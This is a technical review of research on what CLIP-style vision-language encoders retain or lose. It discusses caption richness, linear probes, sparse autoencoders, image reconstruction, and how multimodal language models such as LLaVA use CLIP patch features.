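Ordinary fine-tuning improved retrieval with long captions but made it much worse with short ones, while *SmartCLIP* improved both. These scores measure content that captions mention. They support the idea that selecting dimensions makes partial captions easier to match, but they can't show that standard CLIP had lost the pen or the chair.

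### Do richer captions recover detail?

If sparse captions cause the problem, fuller ones should help. On MAD, each attribute added to the captions improved accuracy, and on CC12M, training on whole captions instead of half captions improved retrieval. Dataset builders can also discard pairs whose text fits the image poorly. Schrodi and colleagues found a smaller modality gap in models trained on filtered data. For one large web collection, their relative measure of the gap was 0.51 with filtering and 0.60 without.

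Longer captions do not always help, however. Xie and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which replacing the original captions with longer ones lowered retrieval accuracy on Flickr30k from 84.2 to 74.1 per cent. They attribute the drop to the model learning the concepts in a long caption as a bundle, which it can't separate when a query names only one. The drop could also occur because a model trained only on long paragraphs gets little practice with short sentences like those in the test.

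Training on more varied captions also has a trade-off. When Xie and colleagues trained their model on COCO with five captions per image instead of one, Flickr30k retrieval rose from 53.6 to 56.4 per cent in one direction and from 39.3 to 41.2 per cent in the other. But retrieval with long captions fell from 85.3 to 85.2 per cent in one direction and by 2.8 points in the other.

We would expect these gains if richer captions only increased the information that images and captions share. The loss still doesn't reward encoding details that even the long captions omit, which is one reason some researchers add an image-only objective. Richer captions might also help the model encode unmentioned details indirectly, if recognising a wider range of named properties requires more general visual features. Retrieval scores can't distinguish this indirect effect from an increase in shared information.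 A direct test would train one model on short captions and another on long ones, then probe both image encoders for a property that neither set of captions mentions.

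## What trained CLIP encoders still contain

Researchers study released CLIP models by examining the trained encoders, since they can't control the training data. They have trained linear probes on embeddings and split embeddings into simpler features, mostly using the final embedding. They have also reconstructed images from patch features.

### Traces of the camera and the image file

Captions seldom mention which camera took a picture or how strongly a website compressed the file. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 frozen image encoders reveal such properties. The encoders included 24 CLIP-style models, 12 models trained on images alone, and 11 trained to classify labelled images. The CLIP embeddings they probed are the same size as the models' final embeddings.

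To test whether encoders retain traces of image processing, researchers processed each training picture with a randomly chosen setting, such as one of six kinds of JPEG compression, and trained a linear probe to identify the setting. The settings were mild, and people often can't see the difference. On ImageNet photographs, CLIP-style encoders could exceed 80 per cent accuracy for compression, sharpening and resizing, where guessing would score 17 per cent for compression and 33 per cent for the other two. Image-only encoders generally did worst.

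Identifying the camera is harder to test fairly, because photographers choose their equipment to suit the subject. A probe could detect a long lens just by recognising a bird. Ramos and colleagues therefore masked the central 95 per cent of each picture, which left too little for the encoders to recognise the subject, and used different photographers for training and testing. Every CLIP-style encoder identified the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20 per cent of the time, and some passed 30 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. No image-only encoder passed 30 per cent, although image-only encoders did best on some other camera properties.

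These traces also affect which images an encoder treats as similar. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, then used one photograph to search for its partner. The search failed more often when the other photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query than when they came from the other type. One encoder fell from almost perfect in the easier condition to below 85 per cent in the harder one. CLIP-style encoders showed the largest differences between the two conditions.

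This looks like good evidence that CLIP keeps information that captions lack, but captions may predict the camera or the compression better than they seem to. For example, websites with different writing styles may also compress their images differently, and keeping a trace of compression would then help lower the loss. Ramos and colleagues did not measure how well captions predict these properties, nor did they probe an untrained encoder, which might preserve some of the same traces.

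They suggest that CLIP-style encoders retain more because their training rarely alters the pictures. Image-only methods often change a picture's colours or blur it, and train the encoder to give the altered versions similar outputs. To test this, they trained a CLIP model on about 15 million image–text pairs with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. The alterations made the probes much less accurate on processing, with a smaller and less consistent effect on camera properties. Alterations can't be the whole explanation, though. SigLIP, a successor to CLIP whose loss is computed separately for each image–caption pair, doesn't use strong alterations but retains less about JPEG compression than some other CLIP-style models. Random alterations would also weaken any link between compression and captions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original traces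 were shared information.

An image-only objective doesn't necessarily preserve more of the image than a contrastive image-text objective does. An encoder trained to ignore colour changes and blur may lose details that a CLIP-style encoder keeps.

### Attributes that CLIP knows but does not match

Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP often can't tell the right caption from "a blue square and an orange triangle". Many researchers concluded that CLIP represents a scene as a bag of words, a list of colours and objects that doesn't record which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether this information is missing or is present but doesn't match between image and text.

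They froze CLIP and trained a separate linear probe for each kind of object. One probe, for example, predicted the colour of the cube from the final embedding of a scene with two objects. They trained probes on caption embeddings in the same way. The test scenes used combinations of colour and object that were absent from the training data. The table gives results for CLEVR, a dataset of rendered geometric shapes, and PUG:SPARE, a dataset of rendered animals whose attributes don't depend on their positions.

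| Test on new combinations | CLEVR (%) | PUG:SPARE (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on image embeddings | 96 | 95 | 12.5 |
| Probe on text embeddings | 100 | 100 | 12.5 |
| CLIP chooses between the right and the swapped caption | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| The same choice after a linear correction | 95 | 94 | 50 |
| The same choice after retraining all of CLIP | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Comparing the probes with the guessing level of 12.5 per cent makes them look slightly better than they are. A probe that could detect only which two colours were in the scene could be right about half the time. As a stricter control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise the attributes in a scene without assigning them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for text. CLIP's image result is well above its control, but the gap for text is smaller.

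The information also survives in crowded scenes, though less completely. As the number of objects grew, the image probes' accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent, while the text probes' accuracy stayed above 80 per cent. Another test filled pictures with green spheres and red cubes and added a single red sphere to half of the pictures. The red sphere differed from the other objects only in its combination of colour and shape. Linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings detected it more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 35 objects. Zero-shot classification stayed at chance. Classifiers on the embeddings of an untrained copy of CLIP also stayed at chance, so the information came from CLIP's training.

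The linear correction multiplies every caption embedding by one matrix $A$ before the comparison:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\langle f(x),\,A\,t(y)\rangle$$

Here $f$ and $t$ are the frozen image and text encoders. With 768-dimensional embeddings, $A$ has about 590,000 entries, compared with 428 million parameters in CLIP. Training starts from the identity matrix, which leaves the scores unchanged, and uses a contrastive loss whose negatives include captions with swapped attributes. The matrix can transform the information in a caption embedding but can't add to it. Its success on the synthetic scenes therefore means that both embeddings already contained information about which attribute went with which object.

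Results with real captions are harder to interpret because swapping words often produces an implausible sentence, and a correction could learn to give such captions low scores regardless of the image. This shortcut helps less on SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose false captions are fluent and sensible. After training on COCO, the correction raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62 to 74 per cent, close to the 75 per cent of a CLIP model that other researchers had retrained with shuffled captions. However, the correction slightly reduced accuracy at classifying single objects.

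These results concern shared information, since the captions state which object has which colour. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training did little to encourage matching these combinations across modalities. This is plausible, because few batches contain two captions that differ only in which object has which colour, so a list of the objects and colours in an image is usually enough to identify its caption.

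### Do single-modality features hold single-modality information?

Probes can find only the properties that researchers think to test. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring components without labels. It is a small network that approximates each embedding $x$ as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,w_i$$

Each $w_i$ is a direction in the embedding space, $z_i$ measures how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. The encoder half of the network computes the activations and sets all but a few to zero, and the decoder half adds up the remaining directions. Training minimises the difference between the sum and the original embedding. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "red" or "two women".

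Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, applied this method to embeddings of COCO images and captions from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and a further vision-language model, AIMv2. For each feature they computed the share of its average activation that came from images:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

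A score of 1 means that only images activate the feature, and 0 means that only text does. In all four models, features near one of these extremes accounted for almost all the activation. For SigLIP 2, 512 of the 4,096 features carried about 99 per cent of the activation, and retraining the autoencoder from other random starting points barely changed these 512 features.

A feature can respond to only one modality even when both contain the concept, so finding many such features doesn't show that most of the embedding is modality-specific information. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many features that activated for only one modality, although their directions barely distinguished images from text. They attribute this to the step that sets weak activations to zero. Suppose captions about red things score 0.6 on a "red" direction, pictures of red things score 0.4, and only scores above 0.5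 survive. The feature then responds only to text, even though the image embeddings also contain red.

In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) argue that ordinary autoencoder training favours such split dictionaries. They prove that if a split dictionary can reconstruct a set of matching embeddings, there is another dictionary in which every image shares an active feature with its caption. The proof may add as many as one new feature per pair, so it doesn't guarantee a compact dictionary.

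Their practical method adds a penalty on the activations $z_i$ of an image and $z'_i$ of its caption:

$$\lambda\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+z_i'^2}$$

If an image and its caption each activate the same feature with strength 1, the sum is 1.41. If they activate different features at that strength, the sum is 2, so the penalty favours shared features. During training, the method also masks the same random features for both the image and its caption. The table shows how many features responded at least once to each modality in 10,000 test pairs.

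| Embeddings and autoencoder | Image only | Text only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on COCO, ordinary | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
| CLIP on COCO, group-sparse with masking | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |
| SigLIP 2 on CC3M, ordinary | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP 2 on CC3M, group-sparse with masking | 1,346 | 2,095 | 6,972 | 1,875 |

Training the autoencoder the new way removed most of CLIP's image-only features, although the embeddings were the same, so most of those features must have come from the autoencoder. The evidence from SigLIP 2 is weaker, because the number of single-modality features fell only slightly and most of the new shared features replaced ones that had never been active. Even the ordinary autoencoder found many shared features in CLIP, but this count treats a feature as shared if both modalities activate it at least once. Papadimitriou and colleagues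 weighted features by how strongly each modality activates them, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

Another explanation is that the split exists in CLIP itself. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (*Same Concept, Different Directions*, 2026) trained separate autoencoders on image and text embeddings and compared the directions they found for the same concept. For 65 object categories that people had labelled in COCO, the average cosine distance between the image and text directions was 0.511, where 0 means identical directions. Independently trained autoencoders agreed more closely when they were trained on the same modality than on different ones, so random variation in training doesn't explain the whole difference.

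An autoencoder with enough capacity reconstructs two such directions best when it gives each its own feature. If it must use one direction halfway between them, it loses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of each feature's squared length, where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions. At a cosine distance of 0.511, the loss is about 26 per cent. In an experiment with CLIP embeddings, Lee and colleagues found that the group-sparse penalty increased the reconstruction error on COCO from 0.090 to 0.105. Keeping separate autoencoders and pairing their features afterwards left the error at 0.089. It also improved retrieval from the sparse features: the right caption ranked first for 16.0 per cent of images, compared with 7.1 per cent.

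Under both accounts, the number of image-only features doesn't measure how much information is unshared. A "dog" feature might respond only to images because text about dogs is encoded along a different direction. Lee and colleagues' mathematical model doesn't cover details missing from captions, since it assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts.

Changing how CLIP is trained can avoid most of the split. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) made the final embedding 72 times larger and allowed no negative values. Most of the model's features responded to both modalities, and its average zero-shot accuracy stayed level with that of an ordinary model. However, the researchers caution that their findings from this newly trained model don't transfer directly to existing CLIP models.

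### Rebuilding pictures from patch features

Training a decoder to reconstruct images from an encoder's features can also reveal lost detail. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this with the patch features of three frozen encoders: SigLIP 2, trained with language supervision; DINOv2, trained by self-distillation on images; and MAE, trained to fill in hidden patches. SigLIP 2's training also included captioning and image-only objectives, so it isn't a clean test of contrastive learning.

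The main measure was rFID, which compares the overall statistics of the rebuilt pictures with those of the originals; lower scores mean the two sets are more alike. SigLIP 2 scored 0.53, DINOv2 0.49 and MAE 0.16. All three beat the 0.62 of SD-VAE, a widely used image compressor trained specifically to reconstruct pictures. By this measure, SigLIP 2, which was trained with language supervision, did only slightly worse than DINOv2, while MAE, which was trained to predict pixels, did much better than both.

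The good scores are less surprising given how much data the decoder receives. A 256-by-256-pixel colour picture has 196,608 numbers, and the encoder turns it into 256 patch features of 768 numbers each, which is the same total. A final embedding of 768 numbers is 256 times smaller, so a faithful reconstruction from patch features is almost no evidence of what the final embedding contains.

A low rFID also doesn't prove that the decoder recovered the details of each picture. Zheng and colleagues trained it partly to match the original pixels and partly with an adversarial loss, which rewards pictures that another network can't distinguish from real ones. According to *One Layer Is Enough* (2025), the adversarial part of such a loss encourages realistic textures, while the reconstruction part preserves low-level detail. A decoder might therefore draw convincing fur on a dog without any information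 about where the real hairs were. Using a larger decoder with the same DINOv2 features also lowered rFID from 0.58 to 0.49, a bigger difference than the one between SigLIP 2 and DINOv2.

To distinguish encoded detail from invented detail, researchers have to compare each rebuilt picture with its original. One common measure is PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which compares them pixel by pixel and is higher when they match more closely. PSNR can worsen even when rFID improves. *FeaTok* (2026) reports an example from a system based on SigLIP that also compresses the features into discrete tokens. Changing the training objective improved rFID from 1.40 to 1.01, so the pictures as a group looked more like real photographs, but lowered PSNR from 17.9 to 17.3 decibels, so they matched their originals less closely. One weakness of PSNR is that it penalises small shifts in texture that people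 barely notice.

*DecQ* (2026) reports that pictures rebuilt from SigLIP 2 features sometimes keep an impression of written text but get its colours wrong. Image-only encoders have similar problems. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that adding together features from several layers of a frozen encoder greatly improved reconstruction, so some detail missing from the last layer was still available in earlier ones. *HiRAE* (2026) reports that pictures rebuilt this way from DINOv3 still had distorted fine structures and shifted local colours. A better way of combining the layers raised PSNR from 22.7 to 26.4 decibels without changing the encoder, which means the typical pixel error fell from about 7 to 5 per cent of the brightness range. The earlier errors therefore arose partly because adding the layers together did not recover all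 the information that the encoder still held.

The same caution applies to failed reconstructions. *Readout Representation* (2025) searched for a picture whose features matched a given set of CLIP ViT-L/14 features, without training a decoder on other pictures. The search was unstable and often produced a single flat colour. This happened across CLIP's layers, including early ones that have had little chance to discard information about the image, so the search method is a more likely cause than missing information.

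In 2023, Kamath, Hessel and Chang tried to reconstruct captions from the final text embeddings of CLIP and similar models. Koishigarina and colleagues cite that work as evidence that CLIP's text encoder struggles with negation and with spatial and numerical reasoning. Their own later text probes recovered colours almost perfectly, but choosing a colour for a known object is far easier than producing a whole sentence. A text decoder can also add details that the embedding doesn't contain, just as an image decoder can add fur. If it writes "yellow banana", the colour may come from what the decoder learned about bananas in training. Captions with unexpected details, such as a blue banana, would make a better test.

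### What each method can rule out

A CLIP-based system can fail because the information is absent, is present but not matched to text, is not used by a later model, or was shared by the image and text but never learned. No single method distinguishes all four causes.

| Method | Features examined | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and processing probes | Final image embedding | The information is present | Whether captions shared it, and whether it affects matching with text |
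| Attribute probes with caption choice and linear correction | Final embeddings of both modalities | The information is present but poorly matched | Whether a later model would use it |
| Sparse autoencoders | Final embeddings of both modalities | Some recurring components and their directions | Whether a single-modality feature holds unshared information |
| Picture reconstruction | Patch features | Details are present if they match the original and the decoder could not have guessed them | Whether those details reach the final embedding |
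| Caption reconstruction | Final text embedding | Unexpected words are recoverable | Whether they match anything in the image embedding |

None of these methods alone can show that training failed to pick up shared information, because that also depends on the content of the training captions.

Researchers have to test a model built on a CLIP encoder to show that it fails to use information from the encoder. Koishigarina and colleagues point to an earlier study in which LLaVA-1.5, a language model with a CLIP image encoder, performed poorly on the kind of search task that their linear classifiers could solve. However, LLaVA-1.5 takes patch features as input, whereas their classifiers use the final embedding, so the comparison doesn't show that LLaVA-1.5 failed to use information it received.

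## Multimodal language models built on CLIP-style encoders

Multimodal language models answer questions about pictures by feeding the output of an image encoder into a language model. An influential early study attributed errors in models built on CLIP, such as failing to tell which way a dog is facing, to the CLIP encoder. Later studies kept the encoder fixed and found that its patch features often contained the information needed to answer correctly, although other encoders' features were much better for some tasks.

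### From patches to an answer

In LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many of these studies use, a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder turns an image 336 pixels wide into 576 patch features of 1,024 numbers each. A small network called a connector converts each patch feature into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model receives these 576 vectors along with the question and generates an answer. LLaVA-1.5 does not use CLIP's final embedding. Training on captions and question-answer pairs updates the connector and the language model but not the encoder.

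Suppose a model gives the wrong answer when asked whether a dog faces left or right. The encoder may have produced the same patch features for both directions, so no later stage could recover the difference. The connector may have merged features that were distinct. Or the language model may have received the difference but not used it, perhaps because "left" was the more common answer in its training data. To distinguish these cases, researchers probe the features at each stage and compare the results with the model's answers. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) probed the encoder, the connector's output and the language model's output.

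The connector and the language model also learn from text. Their training does little to reward passing on details that captions and answers rarely mention, so they, like the encoder, could lose such details.

### Image pairs that CLIP finds alike

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the case against the encoder in *Eyes Wide Shut?*. They searched two large image collections for pairs whose CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 but whose DINOv2 embeddings had a similarity below 0.6. They then looked for a visible difference in each pair and wrote a simple question about it, such as which way a dog is facing. The test, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets a point only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing scores 25 per cent, and a model that always gives both images the same answer scores zero.

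People answered 95.7 per cent of the individual questions correctly. Of the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and GPT-4V scored more than 50 percentage points below people.

Tong and colleagues also sorted the questions into nine kinds, such as orientation, counting and colour, and tested ten CLIP-style models on matching images to short descriptions. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 matched 19.3 per cent of pairs correctly, and the best model matched 39.3 per cent. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two kinds, colour and the state of objects. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP encoders, tended to fail on the same kinds of question as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This is modest evidence that CLIP's weaknesses cause theirs, since there were only nine kinds with 15 pairs each, and CLIP and the language model could find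 the same kind of question hard for separate reasons.

The high CLIP similarity of the MMVP pairs doesn't establish that CLIP had lost the difference between the images. In the toy encoder with a colour block, a red square and a blue square have a similarity of $1-b^2$ when the colour vectors are perpendicular. At $b^2=0.04$ the similarity is 0.96, which is high enough to meet MMVP's CLIP criterion, yet a linear probe can still read the colour without error. The search for pairs also compared embeddings of whole images, whereas LLaVA uses patch features.

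Tong and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving the language model DINOv2 features as well. They added the two encoders' features together in different proportions, and in a separate setup interleaved them so that the language model received both sets. The table includes scores on a separate instruction-following benchmark.

| Model | Image features | MMVP (%) | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
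| LLaVA | CLIP | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| LLaVA | 25% CLIP and 75% DINOv2, added | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| LLaVA | DINOv2 | 13.4 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA | CLIP and DINOv2, interleaved | 16.7 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP, higher resolution | 24.7 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP and DINOv2, interleaved | 28.0 | 82.7 |

DINOv2 evidently gave the language model information it had not been getting from CLIP. But MMVP contains only pairs that DINOv2 separates well, so the test favours DINOv2 by design. The improvement from LLaVA to LLaVA-1.5 is also larger than any improvement from DINOv2. With CLIP features at the higher resolution, the original LLaVA scored 6.0 and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7. LLaVA-1.5 had a newer language model and about four times as much instruction data, so much of the original model's failure must have come from how it used CLIP's features.

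MMVP scores have since risen even with the encoder unchanged. LLaMA-3-V-8B, which uses a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14, scored 50.0 per cent on a version of the test in which models match images with captions. That version may be easier, since a smaller LLaVA-1.5 model scored 36.0 per cent on it. On *BabyVision* (2026), a newer test of basic visual skills such as tracking and fine discrimination, the best model of January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent, while people scored 94.1 per cent. *BabyVision* attributes the models' errors to a "verbalization bottleneck", meaning that models lose whatever they can't easily put into words. We can't tell from the overall score whether this loss happens in the encoder or later.

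### The same encoder, used in two ways

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with language models that use its frozen image encoder, so any difference between them must arise after the encoder. They took the caption with the higher cosine similarity to the image as CLIP's choice. They asked the language models whether the image showed what each caption described, and used the probability of "Yes" as the caption's score.

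Li, Koh and Du's main test, What'sUp, uses photographs of the same two objects in different arrangements, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. As in MMVP, a pair counts as correct only if the model gets both images right. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right. Several of the models are variants that Li, Koh and Du trained themselves.

| Model | Left or right | On or under | In front or behind |
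|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.9 | 23.3 | 7.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.2 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained by Li, Koh and Du | 68.9 | 52.4 | 72.5 |
| The same, with one summary vector per image | 8.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 turned into a contrastive model | 95.1 | 35.9 | 22.5 |
| The same, without the question | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

CLIP's score of 1.9 per cent means it nearly always matched both images of a pair to the same caption. LLaVA-1.5 could not have reached 93.2 per cent from the text alone, because both images of a pair have the same answer options. The frozen encoder's patch features must therefore encode how the objects are arranged, and CLIP's failure on this test comes from how it compares images with captions.

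The retrained models help explain the difference. When the language model received only the encoder's summary vector instead of the 576 patch features, it did worse than guessing. This is consistent with the patch features containing the layout and the summary vector, which becomes the final embedding, lacking it. However, a language model may also have trouble extracting information from one dense vector, and Li, Koh and Du did not probe the summary vector for layout. Linear probes on CLIP's final embedding have recovered which colour belongs to which object, so a language model's failure to use a single vector isn't good evidence that the information is missing.

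More suitable training data did not fix CLIP's failure to tell left from right. After further training on LLaVA-1.5's data, with the image encoder frozen, CLIP still scored only 1.9 per cent on the left-or-right test, and adding captions with the direction reversed lowered the score to 1.0 per cent. Letting CLIP compare captions with patch features and their positions raised it to 22.3 per cent, which is still below chance. Adding a stronger text encoder to that setup reduced the score to 10.7 per cent.

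A model trained with a contrastive loss can still learn to tell left from right. Li, Koh and Du turned LLaVA-1.5 into a model that produces one embedding for an image and a question together, and trained it to match that embedding with the correct caption. It scored 95.1 per cent on left or right, but almost nothing when they removed the question. CLIP's image embedding has to suit any caption, whereas an embedding computed with the question can focus on the relevant detail. The loss of layout in CLIP's matching may therefore come more from using a single embedding for every caption than from the contrastive loss.

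### Reading the features directly

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared the full model's answers with answers computed directly from its image features. They used four frozen encoders, each connected to the same language model. Three of the six tasks involve matching a marked point in one image to one of four labelled points in another. The direct method picks the point whose patch feature is most similar to that of the marked point. A fourth task is judging which of two objects is closer, for which they trained a small network to estimate depth from the features. The other two tasks are matching paintings by style and finding the odd one out among views of 3D objects.

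The table gives the percentage of correct answers for CLIP and DINOv2. In the "blank image" column, the model with the CLIP encoder answered without the picture.

| Task | CLIP, direct | CLIP, full model | CLIP, blank image | DINOv2, direct | DINOv2, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of a similar object | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 53.6 | 22.5 |
| Same point in a changed view or light | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 | 81.9 | 17.0 |
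| Part with the same function | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 41.1 | 15.5 |
| Closer object | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 88.7 | 65.3 |
| Art style | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 67.5 | 53.0 |
| Odd 3D object | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 59.8 | 31.5 |

On most tasks, the model with the CLIP encoder did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. When the encoders' features were tested directly, DINOv2's were much better than CLIP's for matching points, and CLIP's were barely better than guessing at finding parts with the same function. But the language model gave equally poor answers with both encoders, so replacing CLIP with DINOv2 would have helped it little.

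The comparison isn't entirely even, because the direct method starts with the locations of the points and a rule for comparing them, whereas the full model has to find the labels in the picture and work out from the question what to compare. Fu and colleagues also report that they trained only the connector in these models, so the language model wasn't trained on image features. But they found a similar drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoders together with the rest of the model.

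Two further experiments support their conclusion. In the first, adding trainable vectors to the prompt to make the task clearer helped only slightly. In the second, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model helped most on most tasks, and it also reduced the model's bias towards particular answer letters. On the task about parts with the same function, it cut the mismatch between the model's distribution of answers and the correct one from 0.52 to 0.19, where zero is a perfect match, while fine-tuning the encoder raised the mismatch to 0.59.

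It is less clear where the information becomes hard to use. Fu and colleagues applied their direct method to the image features after the connector and inside the language model, and found little deterioration before the last layer. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also found that image representations inside the language model still supported segmentation and point matching. But *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes predicted the coordinates of objects in charts better from the encoder than from the language model, which suggests a problem in passing information from one to the other. The results may differ because exact coordinates degrade more easily than matches between similar patches. A linear probe could also miss coordinates that the language model had recoded nonlinearly.

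*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), a broader comparison of six models, also attributes the failure to the path from the encoder to the answer. It altered the images in three benchmarks and examined the cases where the models' answers responded least. A linear probe on each model's own encoder could often distinguish altered images from originals, yet the answers changed in only 2 to 11 per cent of these cases. The paper subtracts this percentage from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. This gap overstates the failure, because a probe that guessed at random would be right half the time and still produce a gap of at least 0.39. Some alterations may also have been irrelevant to the question. The better evidence is that the same models did respond to visual changes in other cases, so their language models could use the features.

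*VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that vision-language models do best when they can connect what they are looking for to a clear concept in language, and struggle to match shapes or regions that have no obvious name. Captions tend to omit the same kind of detail. A model could therefore fail on the details that CLIP's training did not reward, even if the encoder had kept them.

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted how information spreads between parts of the image in three CLIP-based models, and found that the language model could largely make up for the weaker features. A correct answer therefore shows that the patch features together contain enough information, but that information may be scattered across patches until the language model combines it.

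### What the connector loses

A connector can lose information simply by shrinking the features. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied three connectors in *Lost in Embeddings*. LLaVA's converts each patch's vector separately into a longer one, Idefics2's condenses 576 patch features into 64 vectors, and Qwen2.5-VL's merges each group of four neighbouring patches.

The first test measured how many of an image's nearest neighbours stayed the same after it passed through the connector. For LLaVA and Idefics2, only about half did, and for Qwen2.5-VL only about a tenth. This measures a change in geometry, which can happen without any loss of information. In the toy data, for example, multiplying the colour block by ten would change a red square's neighbours from blue squares to red circles, but would remove nothing.

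Li, Tang and colleagues tested whether the new arrangement was worse by searching a collection of bird photographs for images of the same species. They also trained a network to reconstruct the original patch features from the connector's output. The table gives the percentage of searches that found the right species among the five nearest images, and the reconstruction error on COCO photographs.

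| Model | Features before and after the connector | Bird search before and after (%) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 and 576 × 4,096 | 21.8 and 17.2 | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 and 64 × 4,096 | 30.8 and 25.3 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 and 144 × 3,584 | 11.7 and 26.4 | 1.069 |

After the connector, the search got worse for two models and much better for Qwen2.5-VL, even though Qwen2.5-VL's connector changed the neighbours most. Its developers had continued training the encoder along with the rest of the model, which may explain why its features were most useful after the connector.

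The reconstruction errors are harder to interpret. The features were normalised, so always predicting the average feature would give an error of about 1 if the error is averaged over the features' components, as its size suggests. Qwen2.5-VL's error of 1.069 would then mean that the reconstruction failed completely, although the model can answer questions about images. The choice of reconstruction network also affects the error. When Li, Tang and colleagues replaced LLaVA's simple network with a transformer, the type they used for the other two models, LLaVA's error on one dataset rose from 0.050 to 0.237. They acknowledge they can't tell how much of the error comes from the connector and how much from the reconstruction network.

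Comparisons within one model avoid some of this difficulty. The researchers scored generated captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those people wrote for the same image, giving more weight to distinctive phrases. LLaVA's captions scored 87.0 on the quarter of COCO images with the lowest reconstruction error and 74.0 on the quarter with the highest. For Idefics2, the scores were 66.1 and 40.8. Across all images, the correlation between reconstruction error and CIDEr score was weak for LLaVA (−0.08) and Idefics2 (−0.21), and there was none for Qwen2.5-VL.

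On questions from blind and partially sighted people about their own photographs, LLaVA was less accurate when reconstruction error was high in the part of the image that contained the answer, and slightly more accurate when it was high elsewhere. In one example, LLaVA misread the fifth number in a photograph, and the patches showing that number were among the ten with the highest error. These results support the idea that the connector contributes to wrong answers in LLaVA and Idefics2. They may also reflect cluttered or blurred regions, which would be hard both to reconstruct and to answer questions about.

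### Separating the training data from the objective

Comparisons between CLIP and DINOv2 are also confounded because the two learned from different images. CLIP's came from across the web, while DINOv2's 142 million images were chosen to resemble standard vision datasets and probably contain far fewer signs, documents and charts. To remove this difference, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained CLIP and image-only encoders on the same two billion web images. CLIP also received the captions, and the image-only encoders used DINOv2's training method. They froze each encoder, connected it to the same language model and tested the result on 16 question-answering benchmarks.

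The table gives average scores for encoders with two billion parameters. Each encoder processed two billion examples in training, so those trained on smaller selections processed the same images repeatedly.

| Encoder and training images | All benchmarks | General questions | Visual detail and space | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 53.0 | 72.2 | 55.0 | 36.1 |
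| Image-only, all images | 50.8 | 72.8 | 56.4 | 26.8 |
| Image-only, the 50.3% containing text | 53.4 | 73.0 | 55.6 | 33.2 |
| Image-only, the 1.3% showing charts or documents | 53.7 | 70.7 | 56.2 | 40.4 |

When trained on the same images, CLIP was much better than the image-only encoder at text and charts and slightly worse at questions about visual detail and space. Text in a picture often reappears in its caption, so learning to read it directly helps CLIP match images to captions. An image-only encoder could also learn to read if enough of its training images contained text. CLIP might have improved on the filtered images too, but Fan and colleagues did not report that comparison.

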